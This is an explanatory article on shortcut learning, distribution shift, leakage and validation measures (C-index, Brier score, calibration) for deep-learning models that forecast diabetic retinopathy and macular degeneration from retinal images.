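# Shortcut learning and distribution shift in deep-learning models that predict retinal disease

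## Retinal images, prediction models, shortcuts and distribution shift

Deep-learning models can use an image of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate whether a patient has an eye disease or is likely to get worse. Developers train them on large collections of past images with known diagnoses or outcomes. Two related problems limit the reliability of these estimates. In shortcut learning, a model bases its estimate on something that correlates with disease in the training images but isn't a sign of it, such as the make of camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on, for example when a clinic replaces its camera or begins to serve a different population. A model that relies on a shortcut can perform well before such a change and fail after it.

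### The images and the diseases

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye. It shows the retina and its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the central area responsible for sharp vision). These photographs are cheap and quick to take, but Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, note that camera type, pupil dilation, illumination and image quality alter the picture while the eye stays the same. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the retina. Readers can use an OCT scan to measure the thickness of the retinal layers and see fluid within or beneath them, which a flat photograph shows poorly.

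Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage to the retina's blood vessels from diabetes. High blood sugar alters the smallest vessels until they block, leak or bleed, and the eye then grows new ones that also bleed easily. According to the National Eye Institute's *Diabetic Retinopathy*, the early stages usually have no symptoms, and about 1 in 15 people with diabetes eventually develop macular oedema, in which fluid leaks into the macula and blurs vision. Graders usually score DR from 0 (none) to 4. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* lists the four stages of disease as mild, moderate and severe nonproliferative retinopathy, and proliferative retinopathy, in which new vessels grow. Referable DR is DR severe enough that the patient should see a specialist, usually defined as grade 2 or above or suspected macular oedema.

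Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages the macula. The American Macular Degeneration Foundation's *About Macular Degeneration* defines the early stage by medium-sized drusen, which are yellow deposits beneath the retina, and the intermediate stage by larger drusen or changes in pigment. Late AMD is either geographic atrophy, in which patches of tissue waste away, or wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels leak. Central vision fades over years in dry AMD but usually over days to weeks in wet AMD, according to the MSD Manuals' *Age-Related Macular Degeneration (AMD or ARMD)*. The National Eye Institute's *Age-Related Macular Degeneration* notes that the disease progresses very slowly in some people and faster in others. This variation is a large part of the reason to forecast its course.

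Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Montefiore Einstein's *Diabetic Eye Disease* attributes the damage in open-angle glaucoma to increased pressure. The signs appear mainly at the optic disc on a fundus photograph.

### How a model learns from images and labels

Training starts from a network with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each image the network computes a score *p* between 0 and 1. If the label *y* is 1 for an eye with the disease and 0 for an eye without it, a standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

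−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A diseased eye adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a score of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1. An optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss and repeats this step over many batches of images. The loss formula has no term for blood vessels or drusen, so the model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

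Developers usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes using the training set to fit the model's weights, the validation set to monitor learning during training, and the test set to measure performance after training. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes a loop in which developers train a model, study its errors on the validation set, change the data or the network, and train again. Clinical researchers use "validation" more broadly, to refer to testing a model on held-out patients from the development source (internal validation) or on patients from a different source (external validation).

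A retinal foundation model is a large network pretrained on many retinal images without disease labels, for instance by learning to fill in hidden parts of each image. The network converts any new image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. Other researchers can then adapt the network to a particular task, either by training all the weights further or by freezing them and fitting a small classifier to the embeddings. RETFound is one such model, and *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* tests it against other network designs in sorting fundus photographs into seven categories.

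*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) says this kind of pretraining makes models less sensitive to changes in the images. That claim calls for caution, because a network needs a photograph's hue and sharpness to reconstruct it, and both depend partly on the camera. When Müller and colleagues trained an image-generating network, they left one group of features without a label to capture whatever else the reconstruction required. Without a special penalty, those features also carried information about the camera.

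Forecasting progression is harder than detection because the labels are worse. A grader can label an image for detection on the day it is taken. A progression label depends on what happens later, which clinicians observe only at visits. If a patient has intermediate AMD at one annual visit and wet AMD at the next, the change happened at some unknown point in those twelve months, and may have taken only weeks. Other patients move away, die or reach the end of the study before they progress. The developer knows only that these patients had not progressed by their last visit, which statisticians call censoring. Counting them as non-progressors would train the model on outcomes that nobody observed.

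### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Turning a model's score into a yes or no requires choosing a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases (eyes that have the disease or will progress) that the model flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a model that outputs only yes or no, the AUC is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The C-index extends the AUC to forecasts with censored outcomes and measures how often the patient who progressed first had the higher predicted risk.

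All these figures are averages over the people in the test set. Kooi gives the example of a model with a sensitivity of 100% on images from manufacturer A and 50% on images from manufacturer B. If 90% of the images come from A, the overall sensitivity is 95%. At a site where only 10% come from A, the same model's sensitivity would be 55% (Kooi prints 54%, an arithmetic error).

### A shortcut in numbers

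A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it where the model will be used. In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model to forecast progression to late AMD. Camera A photographed 80% of the patients who progressed and 30% of those who did not, and camera B photographed the rest. A rule that ignores the retina and predicts progression whenever the photograph came from camera A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, so its AUC is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75.

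Counting pairs of patients gives the same result. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, the progressor's photograph comes from camera A and the non-progressor's from camera B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 38%, both photographs come from the same camera. Each of these ties counts as half, which adds 19% and brings the total to 75%.

| Setting (invented) | Progressors on camera A | Non-progressors on camera A | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
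|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 80% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Clinic that owns only camera A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Clinic with the opposite pattern | 30% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

In the clinic that has only camera A, the rule flags everyone and its AUC falls to 0.5, the level of chance. A reversed association does more harm, because the rule then ranks most patients in the wrong order. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses this reversed case to illustrate the problem.

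The camera may correlate with progression because, for example, camera A is in the hospital's specialist clinic, which receives sicker patients. The clinic then influences both the camera used and the outcome. A variable that influences two others is called a confounder, and here it produces a correlation between camera and progression although neither affects the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes such a correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model uses the correlation. Many authors use "confounder" more loosely and apply it to the camera itself.

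Real fundus photographs also contain signals that a network could use as shortcuts. Müller and colleagues used 75,708 photographs of healthy eyes from EyePACS, a Californian screening system for DR. They trained one group of a network's features to predict the patient's age and another to predict which of 14 camera types had taken the picture. A simple classifier then identified the camera from the age features with an accuracy 28% above chance, compared with 45% from the camera features. When they replaced age with ethnicity, the classifier identified the camera 44% above chance from the ethnicity features and 47% from the camera features, but the ethnicity features identified ethnicity itself only 9% above chance. These results show that a network readily picks up the camera signal, but they do not prove that the age estimates depended on it. The experiment did not test detection or progression.

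### Why ordinary testing misses shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate shortcut learning with a toy problem. They trained a network to tell stars from moons on pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and no test on pictures with the same arrangement could have distinguished them.

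A random split of one hospital's records has the same weakness. The held-out patients went to the same clinics and were photographed with the same cameras as the training patients, so the camera rule scores about 0.75 on them too. A larger sample from that hospital would only make the 0.75 estimate more precise. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

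*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points to two reasons a network would take the shortcut even when real signs of disease are present. Training favours whatever is easier to learn, and it favours the less noisy of two predictors. Both tendencies suggest that forecasting progression is more prone to shortcuts than detecting disease, because the early signs of progression are faint and its labels uncertain, whereas a camera leaves much the same mark on every photograph it takes. This is an inference, and direct comparisons of the two tasks would be needed to settle it.

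### Four kinds of distribution shift

Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* that training and deployment data rarely follow the same distribution in practice. To identify what has changed between them, this section uses *X* for the image, *Y* for the label or outcome and, following Castro and colleagues, *Z* for the true anatomy of the eye, which the image records imperfectly.

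**Acquisition shift** is a change in how the eye is imaged, P(*X*|*Z*), such as a different camera, resolution or protocol, while the patient stays the same. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) studies a real case by testing classifiers trained on Canon fundus photographs on Nikon ones. Their performance stayed similar on most detection tasks but dropped for haemorrhage and hypertensive retinopathy.

**Population shift** changes the distribution of eyes, P(*Z*), through differences in age, ethnicity or general health. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) trained models on 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank. The participants were mostly Qatari citizens, with a mean age of about 41, so the researchers expected the models to transfer less well to other populations.

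**Prevalence shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(*Y*). Suppose a progression model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients progress, 40% of those it flags will progress. In a screening programme where 2% progress, only about 5% of those it flags will. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same if progressing and stable eyes look the same in both places. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) adds that a model needs recalibration after such a shift, so that its predicted risks again match observed frequencies.

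**A change in the relation between image and outcome**, P(*Y*|*X*), means that the same photograph now corresponds to a different probability of the outcome. A new treatment can cause this. The National Eye Institute mentions research into whether fenofibrate, a cholesterol medicine, can stop DR from getting worse. If it can, and clinics adopt it, a model trained on untreated patients will overestimate the risk for patients who take it, even if the cameras and the kind of patient stay the same. The relation also changes when graders apply a different scale, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift.

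Authors use different terms for types of shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), for example, places both new scanners and changing patient populations under "covariate shift", the general machine-learning term for a change in the inputs. Shifts also occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compares skin images from clinics in the United States with others from Australia and New Zealand, and finds differences in technology, demographics and disease prevalence. A drop in accuracy between two such datasets does not show which difference caused it.

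### Age, the hard case

Camera make is clearly a shortcut, but age is harder to classify because it is a real risk factor for AMD. Age is also easy to estimate from the retina, and Gerrits and colleagues did so from fundus photographs with a mean error of 2.78 years. A model trained to forecast AMD can therefore lower its loss considerably by estimating the patient's age.

The same experiments show how such a substitution can be mistaken for a discovery about the retina. They predicted cardiometabolic measurements rather than eye disease, but the same mechanism applies to models of eye disease. A model for testosterone explained 54% of the variation between people (an R² of 0.54). When Gerrits and colleagues trained separate models for women and men, R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04, because the original model had mostly been detecting sex. The smaller training sets could not account for the drop,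 since a mixed sample of half the original size still gave an R² of 0.48.

Age does not divide neatly into two groups, and the evidence on it is less clear. For systolic blood pressure, the model's R² was 0.40 across all participants but ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 within four age bands. Some of that drop is expected because any narrower group has less variation to explain. The model also did better than a simple regression on age and sex, so it must have used information beyond those two variables.

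Whether age counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose and where the correlation comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how a dataset was sampled. The link between age and AMD exists in the world, so age is a legitimate input for a tool meant to give the best overall estimate of risk. A developer can still exaggerate the link, for instance by recruiting young volunteers as the group that does not progress. The model will then rely too much on age, and its accuracy will fall in a clinic where nearly everyone is over seventy. Even if the dataset represents the link accurately, it may be of little use to a clinician who already knows the patient's age and wants to know what the photograph adds.

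## Choosing the outcome, the time horizon and the measures of accuracy

Whether adding a retinal photograph to a patient's age improves a forecast depends on the outcome and the time horizon. Disease progression can mean the first small haemorrhage in a healthy retina or the loss of central vision, and the forecast can cover three months or fifteen years. Accuracy on one of these tasks does not reliably predict accuracy on another, so a validator has to choose the outcome and time horizon before looking at any score.

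### Starting stage, endpoint, horizon and unit

The stage of disease at the start largely determines how hard it is to predict progression. Aljied, Saggu and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariable Prognostic Models for Age‐Related Macular Degeneration*, reviewed 20 models that forecast late AMD in people who do not yet have it. Eight of them came from the Age-Related Eye Disease Study (AREDS). In one AREDS analysis, 4%, 50% or 92% of eyes progressed, depending on how severe the disease was at the start. A test set that mixes these groups contains many pairs of eyes that anyone could rank by risk from their current stage. Another model in the review, which forecast wet AMD within a year, had an AUC of 0.88 on eyes with no, early or intermediate AMD but only 0.77 on eyes with intermediate AMD.

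Endpoints for DR vary just as much. The endpoint for DeepDR Plus, a forecasting system discussed below, was any worsening of the DR grade or new macular oedema, so a step from no disease to mild disease counts the same as a step into the proliferative stage. *Unravelling DR progression trends* (Eye on Optics, 2025) describes a study of 22,109 American adults that required a worsening of at least two steps on a finer scale. *Predicting 1, 2 and 3 year emergent referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2024) forecasts new referable DR and new referable maculopathy (damage near the centre of the retina) separately, because the two threaten sight to different degrees. *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* (Haider, Adderley and colleagues, 2023) starts with patients already referred to hospital,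 and its endpoint is the first treatment or the loss of three lines on the eye chart.

Treatment is an easy outcome to find in medical records, but it depends on doctors, drugs and waiting lists as well as on the condition of the eye. Haider and colleagues' model, DRPTVL-UK, uses seven clinical variables and no images. In the records they used to build it, 9.3% of patients reached the endpoint within two years, compared with 37.1% in Sunderland, where they later tested it. In their results summary on ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies, they suggest that changes in diagnosis and treatment could explain the gap, especially the spread of anti-VEGF drugs. Clinicians inject these drugs into the eye to stop abnormal vessels growing and leaking.

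A model's score can also depend on whether the outcome is defined by a clinical sign or by a treatment. Aljied and colleagues list two AUCs for a model from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that predicted the onset of wet AMD within six months. The AUC was 0.745 when onset was defined from the scans and 0.886 when it was defined as the date of the first injection.

Horizons in the AMD review ranged from three months to fifteen years. Forecasting usually gets harder as the horizon lengthens, but accuracy doesn't always fall steadily. One model that used OCT scans had an AUC of 0.92 at 11 months, 0.70 at 18 months and 0.79 at 48 months, with wide margins of error. Nderitu and colleagues trained a separate model for each horizon, and the AUC for referable DR fell from 0.95 at one year to 0.85 at three years. The horizon should match the decision that the forecast will inform. A screening programme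 that might recall patients every two years needs a two-year forecast, while a clinic monitoring the second eye of a patient with wet AMD needs a forecast for the next few months.

The last choice is whether to count eyes or people. A person's two eyes share age, genes and blood sugar, so 280 eyes from 140 people provide less information than 280 eyes from 280 people. Treating a person's two eyes as independent makes the margins of error too narrow. Aljied and colleagues found that most studies gave too little detail to show whether they had accounted for this correlation.

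Risk also differs between an eye and a person. If each eye has a 10% risk of progression, the person's risk of progression in at least one eye is 10% when the eyes always progress together and 19% when they progress independently. Nderitu and colleagues compared the higher of the two eyes' scores with the worse outcome, because referable disease in either eye leads to a referral. That works for ranking people, but the higher score will usually understate the person's absolute risk.

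### When the outcome is only partly known

Survival analysis can use the records of censored patients, and of those who progressed at an unknown time between two visits, without inventing outcomes. Its central quantity is the survival function *S*(*t*), the probability that a patient is still free of progression at time *t*. The developer adjusts the model to make the observed records as probable as possible, and each kind of record contributes a different term:

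| What the record shows | Its probability under the model |
|---|---|
| Progression at exactly time *t* | *f*(*t*), the rate at which *S* is falling at *t* |
| No progression by the last visit, at time *c* (right censoring) | *S*(*c*) |
| No progression at visit *l*, progression by visit *r* (interval censoring) | *S*(*l*) − *S*(*r*) |

Suppose a model gives a patient *S*(1) = 0.9 and *S*(2) = 0.7, with time in years. If she is stable at her first annual visit and has progressed by the second, her record contributes 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If she is stable at the second visit and then moves away, it contributes 0.7.

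This method assumes that patients who leave have the same future risk as similar patients who stay. The assumption fails if, for example, people stop attending because their sight is getting worse. A simpler approach is to keep only patients with a later visit at about the right time, but that can also distort the sample. Nderitu and colleagues required two visits one, two or three years apart, with a tolerance of two to six months. Of 162,339 eyes in their development data, 110,837 qualified. They used the rest, including eyes that already had referable disease, only for pretraining. They note that patients miss 10–15% of appointments in the UK's diabetic eye screening programme, and those who miss them may differ in risk from those who attend.

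Death is a competing event because it rules out later progression. Suppose 100 elderly patients enter a study. In the first year 10 progress and 30 others die, and in the second year 6 of the remaining 60 progress, so 16% progress within two years. Treating the deaths as ordinary censoring gives a 10% risk in each year and a two-year risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. That would be the risk if nobody died, so a clinic that used it to plan appointments would expect too many cases. Haider and colleagues planned to treat death as a competing event if necessary. Death could matter more in AMD, since patients in the HARBOR trial, the source of three models in Aljied and colleagues' review, had a mean age of 78.

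### Ranking, error and calibration in five patients

The table shows five invented patients and a model's estimate of their risk of progressing within two years. Only patient A did so.

| Patient | Stated two-year risk | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error if the risk is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Progressed at year 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| B | 60% | Progressed at year 4 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
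| C | 30% | Progressed at year 3 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| D | 20% | Left after year 2, stable | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E | 10% | Stable at year 5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

**The C-index** measures ranking. A pair of patients is comparable if one of them progressed while the other was still under observation and free of progression. The formula is:

*C* = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × pairs with tied risks) / comparable pairs

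Five patients form ten pairs. Patient A progressed first and had the highest risk, which gives four correct pairs. C progressed before B but had a lower risk, so that pair is wrong. The pairs C and E and B and E are both correct. The other three pairs match D with B, C or E, and nobody knows what happened to D after year 2, so those pairs don't count. The C-index is 6/7, or about 0.86.

**The Brier score** measures the error in the stated risks at a chosen time. If *p* is a patient's stated risk and *y* is 1 for progression by that time and 0 otherwise, the score for *n* patients is:

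Brier score = Σ(*p* − *y*)² / *n*

A perfect Brier score is zero. At two years the five squared errors add up to 0.54, so the score is 0.54/5 = 0.108. For comparison, a forecast that gives everyone the average risk, here 20%, would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This reference score depends on how common the outcome is. If only 2% of patients progress, giving everyone a 2% risk scores about 0.02, so a low Brier score on a rare outcome may mean very little. Studies with censoring give extra weight to patients who remain under observation, to account for those who left. The integrated Brier score averages the score over the whole follow-up period.

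**Calibration** compares stated risks with observed frequencies. The simplest check divides the number of patients who progressed by the number the model expected:

Observed/expected = Σ*y* / Σ*p*

The five predicted risks add up to 2.0, so two patients were expected to progress within two years. Only one did, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.5. On average, the risks are twice as high as they should be, even though the ranking is good. Halving every risk corrects the ratio to 1 but leaves the C-index at 0.86, because the order of the patients hasn't changed. The Brier score improves only from 0.108 to 0.097, because the lower risks are closer to the outcome for the four stable patients but further from it for A, who progressed. Neither the C-index nor the Brier score would have revealed the twofold error.

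The error matters when a clinic acts on a threshold. A clinic that used this model to bring forward appointments for everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would call in people whose true risk is just over 5%.

Five patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice, because the ratio would have been exactly 1 if one more patient had progressed. Haider and colleagues cite guidance that externally validating a survival model requires at least 200 outcome events.

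With enough patients, a validator can also estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether differences between patients are as large as the model predicts. A slope of 1 means they are, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. According to the ISRCTN summary, Haider and colleagues' model ranked patients about equally well in Sunderland (C-index 0.69) and in Surrey and Sussex (0.70), but its calibration was much worse in Sunderland, with a slope of 0.32 compared with 0.87. Researchers usually measure the slope of a survival model on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a patient whose predicted rate of progression is four times another's would really have about 4^0.32 = 1.6 times the rate in Sunderland and 4^0.87 = 3.3 times in Surrey and Sussex. In Glasgow, ranking and calibration were both poor, with a C-index of 0.55 and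 a slope of 0.18. Researchers can often correct calibration by refitting a model to local data, but they need local outcomes to do it.

### DeepDR Plus

DeepDR Plus, published in 2024 by a group in Shanghai, forecasts the time to progression of diabetic retinopathy over five years from fundus photographs taken at a single visit. Its developers first pretrained a network on 717,308 photographs from 179,327 people with diabetes, without using disease labels. They took two crops from each photograph, altered their brightness, contrast and sharpness, and trained the network to give the two crops similar embeddings. They then trained and tested the forecasting model on 76,400 photographs of 19,100 people from another dataset, holding out a tenth of the patients for internal testing.

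The model builds each patient's survival function from a fixed set of standard curves, called Weibull curves:

*S*(*t*) = Σ *w*ₖ exp[−(*t*/*α*ₖ)^*β*ₖ]

Each *α* sets how quickly a curve falls, and each *β* sets whether the risk rises or declines over time. The developers drew these values at random and then kept them fixed. The network supplies only the weights *w*, which add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two curves, and that after five years 10% of patients on the fast curve and 90% of those on the slow curve are free of progression. If the network assigns a photograph weights of 0.3 and 0.7, then *S*(5) = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, so the five-year risk is 34%. The developers ranked patients by their most likely time of progression.

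The study compared three models. One used photographs, and another used only clinical data: age, sex, smoking, duration of diabetes, current DR grade, body mass index, blood pressure, blood lipids and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The third combined the clinical data with the score from the photograph.

| Model, internal test | C-index (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.696 (0.668–0.725) |
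| Photographs only | 0.823 (0.796–0.850) |
| Both | 0.833 (0.807–0.857) |

The eight external cohorts contained 10,768 people, mostly in China, with two cohorts from Singapore. The smallest had 307 people and the largest 3,284. For any progression, the photograph model's C-index in these cohorts was 0.786 to 0.802, slightly below the internal result. The developers give an overall range of 0.754 to 0.846 for the system. They reported year-by-year results for only four of the external cohorts. At least one of the others had only a baseline survey in 2013 and a follow-up in 2018, so progression in year one cannot be distinguished from progression in year four.

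The ranking results are strong, and current grade cannot fully explain them. Among people with no retinopathy at the start, who all had the same grade, the photograph model still had a C-index of 0.826. The clinical model reached only 0.700 to 0.711 for progression from no retinopathy and for two later transitions, to referable and to vision-threatening DR. It is less clear what the photograph model detects. It outperformed the clinical model even on images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, which the developers took as a sign that the method does not need high resolution. At that size the smallest lesions of early DR shrink to about a pixel, so the model probably relied partly on coarser features of the image.

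The evidence on absolute risk is weaker. The developers cite low integrated Brier scores as a sign of strong calibration, but the Brier score measures both ranking and calibration. Their scores range overall from 0.153 to 0.241, and the upper end is close to the score of about 0.25 that would result from giving every patient a 50% risk at all times. The clinical model scored worse than that on the three transitions, at 0.261 to 0.328. This suggests that it fitted poorly, and a standard survival regression on the same variables might have been a stronger comparator. The developers also compared predicted with actual times to progression and found that the photograph model explained 68% of the variation, against 40% for the clinical model. That analysis included only eyes that progressed, and clinicians cannot identify those eyes in advance.

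The developers of DeepDR Plus acknowledge that they trained it on a Chinese population and that it had not yet been used to guide real care. They also ran all eight external tests themselves. No independent group appears to have published a test of it since, although the code is public.

Other teams' models give a rough idea of how much results vary on similar tasks. Nderitu and colleagues' combined model predicted referable DR or maculopathy within a year with an AUC of 0.85, both in south-east London and in an external test in the Birmingham area. *A Time-Series Vision–Language Model for Predicting Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes a system that pairs each photograph with a written summary of the patient's history. The system was trained on more than a million screening visits, and its best AUC for referable DR at one year was 0.707.

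### What the photograph must add

A high C-index does not show that a model has found anything new in the retina. Much of the score may come from reading the patient's age and current grade, which a clinic usually has already. An image model should therefore have to beat a model built from age, current grade and routine clinical data. The quantity of interest is the gain from adding the image:

Gain = *C*(clinical data + image) − *C*(clinical data)

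A fair comparison uses the same patients for both models, fits both with equal care, and reports a confidence interval for the gain in performance. External data provide a better test because a combined model has more ways to overfit to data from the hospital where it was developed.

Current grade is the most important item in the comparison. In AREDS, the three severity groups had progression rates of 4%, 50% and 92%. If the groups were equal in size, a rule using only the group would have an AUC of 0.89. Many of the image models in Aljied and colleagues' review score no higher. The reviewers question whether some of these models find new prognostic information or simply automate the grading of current severity. They also found that conventional regression models often ranked patients about as well as deep learning did. For DR, AJMC's *Clinical Data Predicts Risk of Progression to Proliferative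 Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) describes survival models that use only health records, with age and current severity among the key factors.

Nderitu and colleagues compared a model that used retinal images with one that used clinical data but not current DR grade, which screening programmes record at every visit. The clinical inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, type and duration of diabetes, visual acuity and neighbourhood deprivation. In the external test at one year, the AUC for referable DR or maculopathy was 0.68 for clinical data and 0.85 for images. Both models were also trained to detect mild to moderate DR at the first visit, because early DR is a significant risk factor, but only the image model had photographs that show it. Some of the gap in AUC therefore probably comes from reading the current grade, and the published comparison cannot show how much.

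*AMD-Mamba* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the right test for AMD. Its model forecasts late AMD from AREDS photographs, with a C-index of 0.863 from images alone and 0.887 with genetic and demographic data added. Wu and colleagues then entered the model's high-risk category into a regression with the AMD severity score, age, smoking and genetic variants. After adjustment for these variables, patients in the high-risk category progressed at 2.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 2.00 to 3.82). The image score therefore contains information that the recorded severity does not. However, Wu and colleagues did not report a C-index for the clinical variables alone, so the size of the gain is unknown, and all their results come from cross-validation within AREDS.

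There is a more complete comparison for diabetic kidney disease, which researchers also try to identify from retinal photographs because the eye and the kidney have similar small vessels. *Detection and Risk Prediction of Diabetes Related Kidney Disease Using Retinal Images* (Otabir, Tegegne and colleagues, 2026) reviews six studies. Five detect existing disease and only one forecasts it, so they provide mostly indirect evidence about progression models. The table gives the AUCs from the studies that tested all three kinds of model outside the development data, followed by those from the forecasting study.

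| Test population | Image only | Clinical only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: Singapore, general population | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Detection: Singapore, type 2 diabetes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Detection: Australia, high cardiac risk | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Detection: Northern Ireland, older adults | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Detection: South Korea, health check-ups | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
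| Five-year forecast: South Korea, internal test | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In the first three cohorts, adding the image raised the clinical model's score by 0.01 to 0.06. In Northern Ireland and in the Korean check-ups, the combined model scored slightly lower than the clinical model alone. The Northern Irish difference is well within the margin of error for 265 people. The clinical model in the Korean check-ups used a urine dipstick test, which is hard to improve on because urine reflects kidney function directly.

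In the forecasting study, predictions from the photograph alone were only modestly better than chance, and adding the photograph to the clinical model raised its AUC by 0.02. In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the combined model's AUC fell to 0.72, and it identified only 42% of the people who developed kidney disease. Otabir and colleagues note that a conventional risk equation, tested on 5.2 million people in 28 countries, achieves a median C-index of 0.80 without any image.

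One large study in the review suggests the opposite. Its image model was trained on data from the Shanghai diabetes programme, part of which also supplied DeepDR Plus's pretraining images. The model detected kidney disease with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for clinical data, and its AUC was 0.79 to 0.83 across ten external cohorts. The review gives no clinical-only results for those cohorts, so the model's gain over clinical data outside Shanghai is unknown.

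### How well researchers have validated AMD forecasts

In Aljied and colleagues' review of 20 AMD models, developers had tested only seven on external data, and only four of those seven had a numeric result for ranking. Six studies mentioned calibration, but fewer gave the figures or plots needed to judge it. None recalibrated or updated a model after external testing. The reviewers rated ten of the studies at low risk of bias, so the gaps are not confined to careless work. The reviewers suggest limited data sharing, incompatible imaging devices and small numbers of events as likely reasons.

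No deep-learning model in the review had both a numeric external result and a report of its calibration. Only one of the four numeric external results came from a deep-learning model, which forecast atrophy from OCT scans, and that study did not report calibration.

Only one of the four external tests had at least the 200 events that Haider and colleagues cite as a minimum. In that sample, 294 people progressed, and the AUC fell from 0.858 to 0.750 at five years and from 0.884 to 0.809 at ten. The C-index or AUC stayed level or rose slightly in the other three tests, but these results are less reassuring because they come from far fewer events: 69 eyes in an Australian cohort, 33 people in a French one, and about 40 eyes that developed atrophy in a trial.

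## Checking the data for leakage and built-in shortcuts

Few progression models have had an informative external test, so readers mostly have to judge them by their results on held-out patients from the development data. Those results can be misleading if the test set includes patients whose images were also used for training, or if the patients who progress differ from the others in something besides their retinas. A validator can check for both problems before anyone trains a model, starting with a table listing each image's patient, eye, visit date, clinic, camera, size, label and original source.

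### The same patient in training and test data

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development. This usually happens because images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. A network with millions of weights can memorise the vessels and pigmentation of individual eyes together with their labels. If the test set contains a nearly identical image, the network can repeat the memorised label. Test results obtained this way don't show how accurate the network would be on new patients.

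OCT data are especially prone to leakage because a scan is a stack of cross-sections, or slices, and neighbouring slices show almost the same tissue with similar noise. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, measured the effect on disease detection. They trained the same small network on different splits of the same data. One split assigned individual slices to the training or test set at random, and another kept all the slices from a scan or patient together. The table gives the accuracy on two public retinal datasets, Srinivasan's (45 people, three categories) and two versions of Kermany's (four categories).

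| Dataset | Split as released | Random split by slice | Split by scan or patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan | none supplied | 0.899 | 0.603 |
| Kermany, version 2 | 0.911 | 0.770 | 0.669 |
| Kermany, version 3 | 0.704 | 0.738 | 0.671 |

On Srinivasan's data, a model that was 60% accurate on new people appeared to be 90% accurate. Version 2 of Kermany's data came already split into training and test sets, and several teams used that split unchanged. Tampu and colleagues compared the patient numbers in the file names and found that 92% of the test images came from patients who were also in the training set. They found no such overlap in version 3, and their network was far less accurate on that version's released split.

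The amount of inflation depends on the network. This one had only two convolutional layers, and the researchers did not tune it. Other teams have reported accuracies of 96.6% to 98.7% on version 3's released split, which has no overlap in patients, so a stronger network's accuracy has less room to be inflated.

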